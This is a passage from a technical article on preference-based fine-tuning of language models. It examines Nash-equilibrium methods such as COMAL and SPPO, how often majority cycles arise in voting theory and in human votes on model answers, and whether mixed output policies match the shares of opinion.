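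Extragradient methods, known in this setting as Mirror-Prox, take a trial step before each real one. The trial step updates the model against its current self. The real step starts from the same point but uses each response's win rate against the trial policy. Because the trial policy is slightly further round the loop, the real step points inwards. In the two-to-one cycle with a step size of 1, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 0.46 percent per round when the policy is close to it, almost exactly as fast as it grew under plain self-play. Each step needs two rounds of sampling and training. Optimistic updates need only one, because they extrapolate by using twice the current win rates minus the previous ones. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues set out both methods for language models and leave testing them at scale to later work.

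Their own method, also called COMAL, solves the regularised game, makes its solution the new reference policy and repeats. Each round therefore satisfies

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/τ).

This looks like plain self-play with 1/τ as the step size, except that the win rates are against the new policy instead of the old one. That difference reverses the direction of the spiral. If π* is an unregularised equilibrium, taking logarithms gives

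KL(π*, π_t) − KL(π*, π_{t+1}) = (P(π* ≻ π_{t+1}) − 1/2)/τ + KL(π_{t+1}, π_t).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the policy never moves further from the equilibrium, whatever the value of τ. In the worked example, the first round moves the policy from (0.399, 0.466, 0.135) to (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), and the second to about (0.46, 0.24, 0.30). The policy's divergence from one third each falls from 0.130 to 0.070 and then to 0.040. The influence of the original reference policy fades but is still visible after a few rounds.

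The proof that COMAL reaches an equilibrium assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial policy can produce. Language models give almost every text some probability, while an equilibrium gives none to responses outside the Smith set. The assumption therefore fails if the model can produce even one nonsensical response that loses to every sensible answer. The inequality above still holds, because it needs only an initial policy that covers the equilibrium's responses, but the convergence theorem as stated does not cover ordinary text generation. The theorem does not require exact computation, since each regularised game can be solved approximately.

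### What the experiments measured

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues tested these predictions on three responses, with majorities of 90, 90 and 80 percent around a cycle. These majorities are larger than people with consistent rankings could produce. The unregularised equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), and every run started from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). SPPO circled, as did iterative versions of two common methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO). Iterative DPO switched between policies that each gave one response almost every time.

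INPO converged, but not to the unregularised equilibrium. For the test's penalty of 0.1, the fixed-point equation gives a convergence point of about (0.275, 0.280, 0.445), which loses to the third response 53 percent of the time. COMAL reached the unregularised equilibrium almost exactly, after 200 re-centrings of 25 steps each. The experiment tracked the output probabilities themselves, so it tests the theory directly, but on a problem with three options and no text.

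Their experiments with real language models instead measured how a mixture of two reward models judged the models trained on its choices. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection. The mixture weighted the two reward models equally and stood in for people with different tastes. For each prompt, the model wrote five responses, and the mixture picked the best and the worst as a training pair. Such a mixture can produce cycles, but they did not report how many prompts had one.

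| COMAL's win rate against | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% |

These figures show that the training worked well by the judge's standards, but they provide little evidence about cycles. In a pure cycle, an equilibrium policy that includes every response wins exactly half the time against any rival, so win rates of 60 to 90 percent must come mostly from responses the judge rates better in general.

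The runs were also far from the conditions of the theory. Each had 18 training iterations and updated the reference policy every six, so it went through only three regularised games. The developers kept ητ at 1/3, and at that value the step-size condition in the convergence proof holds only if τ is at least 0.5. The runs used values of τ between about 0.0007 and 0.033. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the three-response test converged without meeting it, so the mismatch does not settle which equilibrium, if any, the large models were approaching.

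Munos and colleagues likewise report only win rates for their test on summarising online posts, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. They varied how much of the reference policy they blended into the opponent. The model trained with a 12.5 percent share did best, beating plain self-play 59 percent of the time and a reward-trained model 60 percent of the time. The model trained only against the unchanged reference policy did much worse, losing to the reward-trained model 85 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment was not meant to show that one approach is superior. They say a fair comparison is difficult because the game relies on a preference model and the reward-based method on a reward model, and the two may differ in quality.

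The judge's majorities between the trained models contain a small cycle. The model with a 50 percent blend beat the reward-trained model (50.1 percent), which beat the plain self-play model (51.1 percent), which in turn beat the 50 percent blend (50.1 percent). Margins this small could easily be noise. The model with a 12.5 percent blend beat all the others, making it the Condorcet winner.

Huang and colleagues' dynamic self-play preference optimisation uses a hybrid preference model that separates a ranking part from a cyclic part. Training starts mainly with the ranking part and brings in the cyclic part later, so that the language model learns what is generally good before it deals with finer conflicts. A schedule can improve the starting point for the last phase, but a plain self-play update would still spiral once the cyclic part is fully included.

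With a preference model built on Gemma-2B-it, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a win rate of 46.8 percent on Arena-Hard. Huang and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed SPPO with a Bradley-Terry or general preference model. Both benchmarks compare a model's answers with those of one fixed opponent, so they can't show whether the model is hard for every opponent to beat, or how it divides its answers when people disagree.

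The most direct evidence of what a trained language model outputs when preferences are cyclic is still the experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, in which a small model named each of three colours about a third of the time. The text-generation experiments above did not measure how often a model gave different answers to the same prompt. To find out where a mixture comes from, researchers would have to sample many answers per prompt, group them by content, and compare each group's frequency with its probability under the reference policy and under both equilibria.

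### Several models learning together

Some newer methods train against more than one opponent. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, by Wu and others (2026), trains a policy against a population of other policies. According to Vojnović, the update that Wu and others analyse also pulls each policy towards the geometric mean of its opponents, and their guarantee covers the average over time, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T. This guarantee therefore has the same practical drawback as the one for plain self-play. They give no formal guarantee for opponents with different preference data, because the game is then no longer constant-sum.

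Vojnović analyses that case for a network of models, such as one run by several institutions that can't share their data. Each model has its own preference data and gives some weight to the current policies of the others. The result depends on the choice of each model's reference, which it must stay close to, and its challenger, which it competes against. Either can be fixed or an average over the models that the model observes.

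| | Fixed challenger | Averaged challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Each model ends with its own policy, independently of the rest | Policies can keep differing, but at a fixed point their average is close to a maximal lottery |
| Averaged reference | All models converge on the response with the highest weighted reward | The time average of the collective policy is close to a maximal lottery |

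With an averaged reference, each model's preferences are weighted by its influence divided by its penalty τ. A model's influence is its long-run share of attention, where attention from widely observed models counts for more. A model with a smaller τ optimises harder, so its preferences get more weight even if the other models give it no extra attention. With a fixed reference and an averaged challenger, the result holds for any set of weights, with an error that depends on the penalties and on how much the policies differ.

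In one of Vojnović's examples, the outcome depends on whether the challenger is fixed. A central model has a quarter of the influence and scores y0 above y1 by 6 points. Two other models share the remaining three quarters, and each scores y1 above y0 by 1 point. All three have the same τ. If the challenger is fixed, the weighted rewards determine the outcome. These are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 for y0 and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for y1, so all three models settle on y0. If the models compete against one another, only the probability of winning matters. The central model then contributes at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for y0, while the other two contribute 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17 for y1, so the models settle on y1.

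Vojnović tested only the fixed-challenger rule on language models. Three copies of a small model trained for 25 rounds, each towards a different quality that people had rated in HelpSteer2, a public dataset. On prompts where weighted and unweighted rewards favour different responses, the collective policy favoured the response that the weighted rule predicts in 94 percent of cases under one set of weights and 93 percent under another. The experiment measured probabilities for only two fixed responses per prompt, and two responses can't form a cycle.

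## How often human majorities over responses are cyclic

The unregularised game outputs a mixture only when no response is a Condorcet winner, so the mixture's practical importance depends on how often prompts lack one. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of responses grows, a majority cycle becomes almost certain and a Condorcet winner very unlikely. The proofs apply to a small panel of raters ranking an enormous list of responses. Under the same assumptions, the population the raters are drawn from can have a clear Condorcet winner and no cycles.

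### A small panel and a long list

Suppose m raters each rank n responses without ties, independently of one another. Under the simplest assumption, which voting theorists call impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. Liu and colleagues prove that when m and n are both at least 3, the probability of a majority cycle is at least

1 − c1·exp(−c2·n),

where the positive constants c1 and c2 are the same for every panel size.

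For three raters, the proof splits the responses into separate groups of three. Each group has the 1 in 18 chance of a cycle given earlier, since 12 of the 216 possible sets of rankings produce one. The groups are independent, so the chance that none has a cycle is 17/18 raised to the number of groups. That chance falls below one half at 39 responses and below 5 percent at 159. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is lower, because responses from different groups can also form cycles. For four raters, the proof needs groups of four, because four raters cannot produce a strict majority cycle over three responses.

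The Luce model allows some responses to be better than others by giving each response a positive weight λ. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, picks a second choice in the same way from the remaining responses, and continues until every response is ranked. Equal weights give impartial culture. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers A and B, the bound on cycles has the same form, but c1 and c2 depend on A, B and m.

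The guarantee in this version weakens quickly as the panel grows. If B is twice A, the explicit bound in the proof guarantees at least an even chance of a cycle with three raters only when there are about 29,000 responses or more. With 101 raters, the required number of responses has about 140 digits. The actual probability of a cycle may be much higher, since the proof counts only one way for each group of three responses to form a cycle.

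### Why a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely

A cycle doesn't affect the equilibrium when there is a Condorcet winner, so the theorem on Condorcet winners matters more for the game. For a fixed panel of at least three raters and weights within fixed bounds, Liu and colleagues show that the probability of a Condorcet winner is of order

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. The exponent is −1/2 for three raters, −2/3 for five and −3/4 for seven. It approaches −1 as odd panels grow. For even panels it is exactly −1, because a tie is enough to stop a response from being a Condorcet winner.

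The earliest results assume that all rankings are equally likely. Garman and Kamien conjectured in 1968 that the probability of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as the number of responses n grows, and May proved in 1971 that it falls at least as fast as 1/√n for any fixed panel of three or more raters. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found the exact rate for odd panels. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) credits May with the case of three raters and Sauermann with the larger ones. Sauermann also showed that other distributions over rankings make a Condorcet winner much less likely, so equally likely rankings are not the worst case, contrary to what some authors had suggested.

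The exponent for three raters comes from how high all three must rank a response for it to be a Condorcet winner. A response y is not a Condorcet winner if two raters prefer the same other response to it. If each rater ranks k responses above y, any two raters have about k²/n of those responses in common, so they are likely to have none in common only if k is at most about √n. With 10,000 responses, y has to be in roughly the top 100 for all three raters. The chance of a given response ranking this high with all three is about (1/√n)³. Multiplying by the n responses that could win gives a probability of about n × n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2) that a Condorcet winner exists.

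With m raters, any l = ⌈m/2⌉ of them can block a response y by all preferring the same alternative to it. To avoid this, y has to rank in about the top n^(1−1/l) of the n responses for every rater. The chance that a given response does so is about n^(−m/l), so the chance that at least one of the n responses does is about n^(1−m/l).

To handle unequal weights, Liu and colleagues have each rater draw an independent score for every response from an exponential distribution with rate λ, then rank the responses from smallest score to largest. This produces exactly the Luce rankings. Once y's scores are fixed, its contests with the other responses are independent, and the bounds on the weights limit how far the result can differ from the equal-weight case.

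For three raters and equally likely rankings, we calculate that the probability of a Condorcet winner among n responses is about 2.78/√n − 2/n when n is large. This gives 26 percent for 100 responses, 9 percent for 1,000 and 3 percent for 10,000. Liu and colleagues show that the probability still tends to zero as n grows if a minority of raters do not follow the assumed probability model. In a panel of seven, for example, two raters can choose any rankings and even coordinate them, provided they do so independently of the other five.

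### The population behind the panel

The exponential scores also give the share of the whole population that prefers one response to another. A randomly chosen person prefers yi to yj if yi's score is smaller, which has probability

∫ λi·exp(−λi·t)·exp(−λj·t) dt = λi/(λi + λj), with t running from 0 to infinity.

This is the Bradley-Terry model with scores r(y) = log λ, and a majority always prefers the response with the larger weight. The Luce population therefore has no majority cycles, whatever the weights and however many responses there are. (Liu and colleagues distinguish their model from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer rankings, but the two use the same formula for the probability of a ranking.)

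This undercuts Liu and colleagues' conclusion about reward models. They write that "human preferences cannot be accurately captured by a reward model with high probability", but under their own assumptions, log λ is a reward that exactly reproduces every population vote share. The majorities that a reward cannot represent are those of a particular small panel. Another of their theorems applies to the population itself: under Bradley-Terry preferences without ties, the game and fully optimised reward-based fine-tuning output the same response.

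If one response has the largest weight and the number of responses is fixed, a large enough panel will almost certainly make that response the Condorcet winner. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance that m raters fail to give a majority to whichever of two responses the population prefers is at most exp(−2md²), where d is the amount by which that response's vote share in the population exceeds one half. Summing this bound over the rivals gives an upper bound on the chance that the favourite loses or ties any contest.

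In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, one response, the favourite, has a weight of exp(0.5), about 1.65, and the others all have a weight of 1, so 62 percent of the population prefers the favourite to any given rival. With 300 responses, the favourite is the panel's Condorcet winner only about 0.2 percent of the time with three raters, but more than 99.9 percent of the time with 500. The other 299 responses are tied in the population and would almost certainly still form cycles in the larger panel, but the equilibrium would assign them zero probability when the favourite beats them all.

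Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when the number of raters and the number of responses grow together. Hoeffding's inequality gives part of the answer for a favourite with a fixed lead. The 62 percent favourite has at least a 95 percent chance of winning with about 290 raters for 300 responses, or about 560 raters for a million. The number of raters needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses.

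This changes when the leading responses have nearly equal weights. Suppose the weights of 300 responses are evenly spaced between 1 and 2. The best response then wins only about 50.04 percent of the vote against the second best, and it would take more than a million raters to tell which is better. Because the weights have fixed bounds, adding responses without limit must produce many such near-ties somewhere in the list. A small panel will often rank these responses in a cycle, but choosing the wrong one hardly changes how many people are satisfied.

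With exactly equal weights, every pair is tied in the population, and cycles don't disappear as the panel grows. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) derives the limiting probability of a Condorcet winner for any fixed number of candidates. For three candidates it is about 91.2 percent, which leaves 8.8 percent for cycles. The margins shrink towards zero, however, and a typical margin in an electorate of a million is about a tenth of a percentage point. The equilibrium depends on the ratios of these margins, so it still mixes the three responses, but any other choice among them would win almost as often.

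The Luce model also leaves out the differences that a mixed policy might preserve. Every rater draws a ranking from the same distribution, so raters differ only by chance and not because they belong to groups with lasting differences in taste. A population of several groups, each following its own Luce model, can have a real cycle. For example, if three equal groups each give weights of 9, 3 and 1 to their first, second and third choices, and the order of the responses rotates from one group to the next, the majorities around the cycle are about 53 percent, however many people vote. How often such cycles occur depends on which groups exist and what they want, which the theorems don't address.

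### Which limit fits fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues justify their limit by pointing out that the number of raters is finite in practice, while a model can generate unlimited responses. This fits a case where only a fixed committee's preferences count, such as five specialists whose judgments a medical model is supposed to follow. If each specialist has an opinion on every possible response, the committee's majorities are the right target, and they may well contain cycles.

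In most fine-tuning data, a rater sees two responses or a handful, and different raters see different pairs. The preference model has to predict how people in general would vote, including on responses that nobody has judged. It can combine evidence from thousands of raters even if each pair has only one label. If it learned the votes of a Luce population perfectly, its predictions would contain no cycles.

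Raw labels can form cycles even when majorities do not. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer y1 to y2 and 60 percent prefer y2 to y3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 69 percent then prefer y1 to y3. If a different randomly chosen person judges each pair, the three judgments form a cycle 22 percent of the time. With enough data, the preference model should learn to treat these cycles as noise. Its remaining errors can still create cycles in its predictions, most easily among responses that are nearly tied, so an equilibrium computed from those predictions may be mixed because of model error rather than disagreement among people.

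The limit of infinitely many responses also depends on the assumption that every response gets an independent chance with every rater. Suppose 999 people in 1,000 prefer a sensible answer to any given piece of gibberish. In the Luce model, the sensible answer then has 999 times the weight of each piece, so if a rater ranks it together with a million pieces of gibberish, it has only about a 0.1 percent chance of coming first. Real people would presumably reject nearly all the gibberish for the same reason, however much of it there was. In the limit, weak competitors get an unlimited number of independent chances, so a strongly favoured option still fails to be a Condorcet winner, a result Liu and colleagues call surprising.

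For a general-purpose model, the large-population limit seems closer to what the developers are trying to learn. The small-panel theorems are still a useful warning that data from a few raters per prompt can make cycles look common when the underlying population has none. Liu and colleagues caution practitioners that raters typically rank only a few responses.

### Elections and surveys

Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 article by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cycles occur outside theoretical examples. Kurrild-Klitgaard found a majority cycle in Danish voters' preferences for prime minister. This shows that a large electorate can have a cycle, but not how often this happens.

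Van Deemen's 2014 review of the empirical literature covers 265 elections from 37 studies and counts 25 with a Condorcet paradox, a rough frequency of 9.4 percent. This is probably too high for elections in general, because researchers have more reason to publish an election with a cycle than one without. The review also mixes small committees with large electorates.

Andrew Myers, who runs the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a website for ranked polls, analysed more than 10,000 of its non-political polls. Cycles appeared in about 17 percent of polls with at least 10 votes, about 2 percent of those with at least 100, and about 1 percent of those with at least 300. If voters were equally likely to hold any ranking, the rate of cycles for a given number of options would not fall towards zero as the electorate grew. We would expect the decline if most cycles in small polls came from chance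 in who votes. The larger polls may also differ in their options and voters, so electorate size may not explain the whole decline.

One reason to expect cycles to be rare is that voters often compare options along a common dimension. Suppose responses differ mainly in how cautious they are, each person has an ideal level of caution, and people like a response less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. The response favoured by the median person then beats every other. Against a bolder response, it has the support of the median person and everyone who wants at least as much caution, and the same reasoning applies against a more cautious one. A cycle therefore requires preferences that don't fit this pattern. Duncan Black made this argument about committees in 1948.

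A cycle rate of a few percent in elections doesn't necessarily apply to model responses, though. Parties and campaigns may organise voters along a few dimensions, while two answers to a request for advice can differ in accuracy, tone, length and moral outlook at once. Samples from one model can also be very similar, which makes near-ties more common.

### Human votes on model answers

LMArena, a public leaderboard, collects many human votes on language models. A user writes a prompt and picks the better of two models' answers. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computed the maximal lottery from these votes, and it put all its probability on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. So no other model in the comparison beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in the pooled votes, and there was no cycle at the top. Cycles among the other models would not have affected the lottery.

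These votes compare models across many prompts, though, and pooling prompts can create cycles as well as hide them. Suppose everyone ranks three models A ≻ B ≻ C on cooking questions, B ≻ C ≻ A on legal questions and C ≻ A ≻ B on coding questions, and the three kinds of prompt are equally common. The pooled votes then form a cycle in which each model beats the next two to one, although everyone agrees on every prompt. Conversely, if two prompts have equally strong cycles in opposite directions, pooling them leaves only ties.

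Khalaf and colleagues use invented votes from two language groups to show how pooling votes can hide a cycle. English speakers have a consistent order over three models, while Spanish speakers have a cycle, and every majority within each group is 80 percent. Once English speakers make up more than half of the pool, the cycle disappears from the combined vote. The majorities in the Spanish cycle are too large to occur if every voter ranks the three models consistently.

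In the real votes, Khalaf and colleagues report that two randomly chosen language groups favoured opposite models 42 to 47 percent of the time for the five pairs of models with the most disagreement. When individuals are consistent, this kind of disagreement is necessary but not sufficient for a majority cycle.

A leaderboard vote also can't show a cycle over the responses to its prompt, because it records only one person's choice between two of them. The same is true of any preference dataset with a single comparison per prompt.

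### Cycles without a divided public

Researchers build some cycles into preference data deliberately, as in the artificial preferences that Huang and colleagues used to test their hybrid model. One way to build such a cycle is to treat quality criteria as voters. Suppose three responses score (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. If the response that scores higher on more criteria wins each comparison, the first beats the third, the third beats the second and the second beats the first. A preference model that learns this pattern can represent cycles, but the test doesn't measure how often human majorities are cyclic.

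A single judge can also produce a cycle by using different standards for different pairs. Suppose response A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C, but C sounds the most confident and A the least. A judge who goes by tone when the difference in quality is small will prefer B to A and C to B. If the difference in quality between A and C is large enough to notice, the same judge will prefer A to C, which completes the cycle.

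There is good evidence that language models used as judges are sensitive to tone in this way. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open models choose between pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a collection of open-ended conversations. They then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. On average, the judges changed their choice in about 35 percent of cases. When they scored each answer separately, the preference implied by the scores changed in only about 9 percent.

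In another test, Tripathi and colleagues asked the judges to consider only whether answers followed formatting instructions, and used pairs that did so equally well. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent, although the instructions explicitly allowed ties. A judge that rarely declares a tie has to separate equally good answers by something else, such as tone.

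The 35 percent figure shows that a judge may decide close comparisons by features that have little influence on its separate scores, and the example with A, B and C depends on this. The figure doesn't estimate how often model judges are cyclic, because the rewritten answer is a new response and a changed verdict is therefore not itself a cycle.

The source of a cycle matters when developers train on a model's judgments instead of people's, because the game treats every cycle in its payoff table the same way. If a judge's inconsistency creates the cycle, the equilibrium is mixed even when everyone in the population would choose the same response, so the mixture does not protect any minority. Individual people can also be inconsistent, which Liu and colleagues suggest strengthens the case for modelling preferences directly. Such a model would predict votes more accurately, but a cycle within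 one person's choices gives no reason to serve several groups, because it is not a conflict between people.

### Measuring the frequency directly

None of this evidence gives a usable estimate of how often human majorities over responses to the same prompt are cyclic. An estimate would require many people to judge the same set of at least three responses. If 400 people each ranked ten responses, every ranking would supply a vote on all 45 pairs, and the standard error of each vote share would be about 2.5 percentage points. This would be enough to establish a cycle with two-to-one majorities, but not one with 52 percent majorities.

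The researchers would have to report the margins as well as the number of cycles. If every ranking of the ten responses were equally likely, about 8.8 percent of the 120 sets of three, or roughly ten sets, would show a cycle even with a very large sample. A count alone would therefore not distinguish near-ties from substantial conflict. Asking some people to rank the same responses again would help separate disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's rankings.

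The answer would also depend on which responses and prompts the researchers chose. They would have to group the responses by content to tell cycles among different views from cycles among paraphrases. Factual questions probably have few cycles among clearly different answers, while moral and political questions seem more likely to divide people along several dimensions. A separate estimate for each kind of prompt would be more useful to developers than one overall rate, especially if the sample included the contested questions where they most want varied output.

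## Whether output probabilities match the shares of opinion

When a cycle leads the game to output a mixture, the claim that the mixture reflects the diversity of opinion can mean at least three things. Mixing means only that the model doesn't always give the same response. Coverage means that every response that is somebody's favourite has a positive probability. Proportionality means that each response's probability equals the share of people whose favourite it is, so a response that 30 percent of people like best is given 30 percent of the time. A proportional output has coverage, and an output with coverage is mixed whenever people have different favourites.

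Liu and colleagues base their claim that the game preserves minority preferences on mixing alone. They value mixing because a model that always gives one response, even a popular one, can suppress minority views, especially when a prompt asks for an opinion rather than a fact. But addressing this concern requires coverage of those views, which the game doesn't guarantee. In the earlier cycle of four responses, the model would never output y4 even if a third of people ranked it first.

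### Shares and probabilities in a cycle of three

Proportionality fails even when the output covers every favourite. Take again the three groups that form the cycle, with shares g1, g2 and g3 that are each below one half. These are also the first-choice shares of y1, y2 and y3, while the game's output, as shown earlier, is

(1 − 2g3, 1 − 2g1, 1 − 2g2).

The two are equal only if g1 = 1 − 2g3. Since the shares add up to 1, this means g2 = g3. The condition for y2 similarly gives g1 = g3, so the output is proportional only when each group is exactly a third of the population.

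| First-choice shares (y1, y2, y3) | Output of the game |
|---|---|
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 50%, 20%, 30% |
| 45%, 35%, 20% | 60%, 10%, 30% |
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 96%, 2%, 2% |

In the last row, two groups are the same size, but one sees its favourite 96 percent of the time and the other 2 percent. The second group sees its favourite no more often than a group that makes up 2 percent of the population.

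If group 3's share of the population is d percentage points above a third, the output probability of y1, which that group ranks second, is 2d points below a third. The same holds for the other two groups and their second choices. The output is therefore twice as uneven as the population, and the unevenness falls on different responses. This is because the game sets each probability to stop an opponent from exploiting the other two responses, so the number of people who like a response best affects its probability only indirectly.

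### What pairwise votes leave open

No rule can recover first-choice shares from pairwise votes in general, because populations with different first-choice shares can produce identical pairwise votes. The two populations below have the same cycle.

| Ranking | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 | 20% | 20% |
| y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y1 | 40% | 20% |
| y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2 | 20% | 40% |
| y1 ≻ y3 ≻ y2 | 20% | 0% |
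| y2 ≻ y1 ≻ y3 | 0% | 20% |
| First choices (y1, y2, y3) | 40%, 40%, 20% | 20%, 40%, 40% |

In both populations, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, each with 60 percent of the vote. The game outputs each response a third of the time for both populations, which doesn't match the shares of first choices in either. Any other method that uses only the pairwise votes must also produce the same output for both populations, so it can't match the first choices of both.

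Output probabilities can fail to match the shares of opinion even when there is no cycle. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two populations. In the first, three equal groups rank y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3, y2 ≻ y1 ≻ y3 and y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2. In the second, two thirds rank y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 and one third rank y3 ≻ y2 ≻ y1. In both, y1 beats y2, y1 beats y3 and y2 beats y3, each by two to one. But a third of the first population ranks y2 first, while nobody in the second does.

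Random dictatorship, a rule from voting theory, meets proportionality exactly. It picks a person at random and outputs their favourite response. Using it requires knowing people's favourites, which separate pairwise votes don't reveal. Developers could learn more by linking each person's answers. With three responses, y1's first-choice share is the share of people who prefer it to both y2 and y3, so asking each person to compare y1 with each of the other two would be enough to find it. With more responses, each person would have to compare a candidate with all its rivals or name a favourite from the list. Most preference datasets contain neither kind of record.

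### Preference matching and its target

Xiao and others took a different approach in 2024 by defining a target distribution in terms of scores. According to Shi and colleagues, they argued that when 51 percent of people prefer one response to another, it is unwise to disregard the other 49 percent entirely. If the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores r(y), their preference-matching policy is

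π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y')), summed over all responses y'.

With two responses, this reproduces the vote exactly, so if people split 51 to 49, the model gives one response 51 percent of the time and the other 49 percent. With more responses, it matches the share of people who rank each response first if people's rankings follow the Luce model with weights exp(r(y)).

Bradley-Terry votes alone don't guarantee this, however. Suppose three responses have weights exp(r) of 4, 2 and 1. Then y1 beats y2 and y2 beats y3 by two to one, y1 beats y3 by four to one, and the target probabilities are about 57, 29 and 14 percent. A population produces exactly these votes if, of every 15 people, eight rank y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3, two rank y1 ≻ y3 ≻ y2, two rank y2 ≻ y1 ≻ y3 and three rank y3 ≻ y2 ≻ y1. About 67 percent of these people rank y1 first, 13 percent y2 and 20 percent y3. The target gives y2 twice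 the probability of y3, although more people rank y3 first.

Paraphrases can also make output probabilities differ from the shares of opinion. If half of people favour answer A and half favour answer B, each answer gets half the probability. Adding a second wording of B that ties with the first gives all three responses equal scores, so the two wordings of B together get two thirds of the target probability, even though opinion is still evenly split.

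Reward-based fine-tuning with a KL penalty outputs the target policy π* if τ is 1 and the reference policy is uniform. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from a reference policy that is far from uniform, so its output generally differs from π* even at τ = 1. Shi and colleagues credit Xiao and others with matching the target by modifying the regularisation term.

The preference-matching policy is defined only for Bradley-Terry preferences, which never contain cycles. So when the unregularised game outputs a mixture and there are no ties, there is no such policy to compare it with. Shi and colleagues describe defining one for other preferences as an open problem. First-choice shares are an obvious candidate, but developers can't recover them from the votes, as populations A and B show.

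### Why changing the payoff does not help

The plain game misses the target even when the target exists, so Shi and colleagues ask whether another payoff could reach it. Payoffs that always select a Condorcet winner cannot, because under Bradley-Terry preferences they output that winner every time. Shi and colleagues' theorem also covers payoffs that don't always select a Condorcet winner.

Shi and colleagues suppose that the target π* gives positive probability to all n responses, and they look for a game in which π* is the only equilibrium policy. The payoff must be a constant C when both players give the same response, and f(π*(y_i)/π*(y_j)) when a player gives y_i against a different response y_j, where f is a smooth function. Neither C nor f may depend on the target or on n. They restrict the payoff in this way because, under the Bradley-Terry model, developers can learn only the ratio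 of the two target probabilities from a pair's vote share. They prove that no payoff of this kind makes π* the only equilibrium policy for every target.

The proof starts from the fact that if π* is the only equilibrium policy and includes every response, it must earn the same expected payoff against each response the opponent could give. If some response gave the opponent a worse result than the others, the first player would have room to adjust its policy without lowering its guarantee, and π* would not be unique. This equality has to hold for every target, so it must survive moving a little probability from one response to another. Comparing the effect of such a shift against two different opposing responses, which takes at least five responses in all, shows that x·f(x) must be a linear function of x. So f(x) = A + B/x for some constants A and B, and the expected payoff of π* against y_j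 becomes

A + (C + (n − 1)B − A)·π*(y_j).

For this to be the same against every y_j, A must equal C + (n − 1)B. But A, B and C can't depend on n, so B must be zero and A must equal C. All payoffs in the game are then equal, so every policy is an equilibrium, which contradicts uniqueness.

Shi and colleagues give two payoffs that do produce the target when developers have more information. One is π*(y_i) + π*(y_j), minus 1 if the two responses are the same. The penalty for a match lowers the first player's payoff if it is predictable, and the other terms reward it for giving more likely responses more often. But this payoff uses the target probabilities, and calculating those requires summing over every possible response.

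The other payoff is −π*(y_j)/π*(y_i), plus n if the two responses are the same, so it depends only on a ratio unless the responses match. For the weights of 4, 2 and 1, the payoffs are as follows.

| Payoff to the row | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| y2 | −2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| y3 | −4 | −2 | 2 |

If the first player gives the three responses with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, its expected payoff is zero in every column. The diagonal entries depend on the number of responses. A developer who thought there were four responses instead of three would put 3 on the diagonal instead of 2, which would shift the output from (0.571, 0.286, 0.143) to (0.525, 0.295, 0.180). For a language model, the number of possible responses is extremely large, and developers don't know which of them to count.

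The theorem covers only games without regularisation. In a regularised game with the log-odds payoff, Bradley-Terry preferences, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, a player's best reply to any opponent is proportional to exp(r(y)). The equilibrium is therefore exactly the preference-matching policy. Shi and colleagues leave regularised games to future work, along with payoffs that are continuous but not smooth. In practice, a uniform reference policy over all texts would be unusable because almost all texts are gibberish. The preference-matching policy itself, like the Luce model, could also give most of its probability to gibberish, however low each piece scores, because there are so many pieces.

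### Bounding the shares from the votes

Kim and colleagues accept that pairwise votes don't determine the first-choice shares and ask what the votes can still rule out. If y is your favourite, you vote for it against every rival. So the share of people who favour y can't be larger than its lowest vote share,

u(y) = the minimum of P(y ≻ y') over all other responses y'.

In the 45/35/20 population, the lowest vote shares are 0.45 for y1, 0.35 for y2 and 0.20 for y3. Each is an upper bound on the share of people who rank that response first. The bounds add up to 1, and so do the first-choice shares, so each share must equal its bound. The votes determine the first-choice shares in this way whenever the population has only the three rankings of the cycle. The game's output of (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) does not match these shares, even though they can be calculated from the votes.

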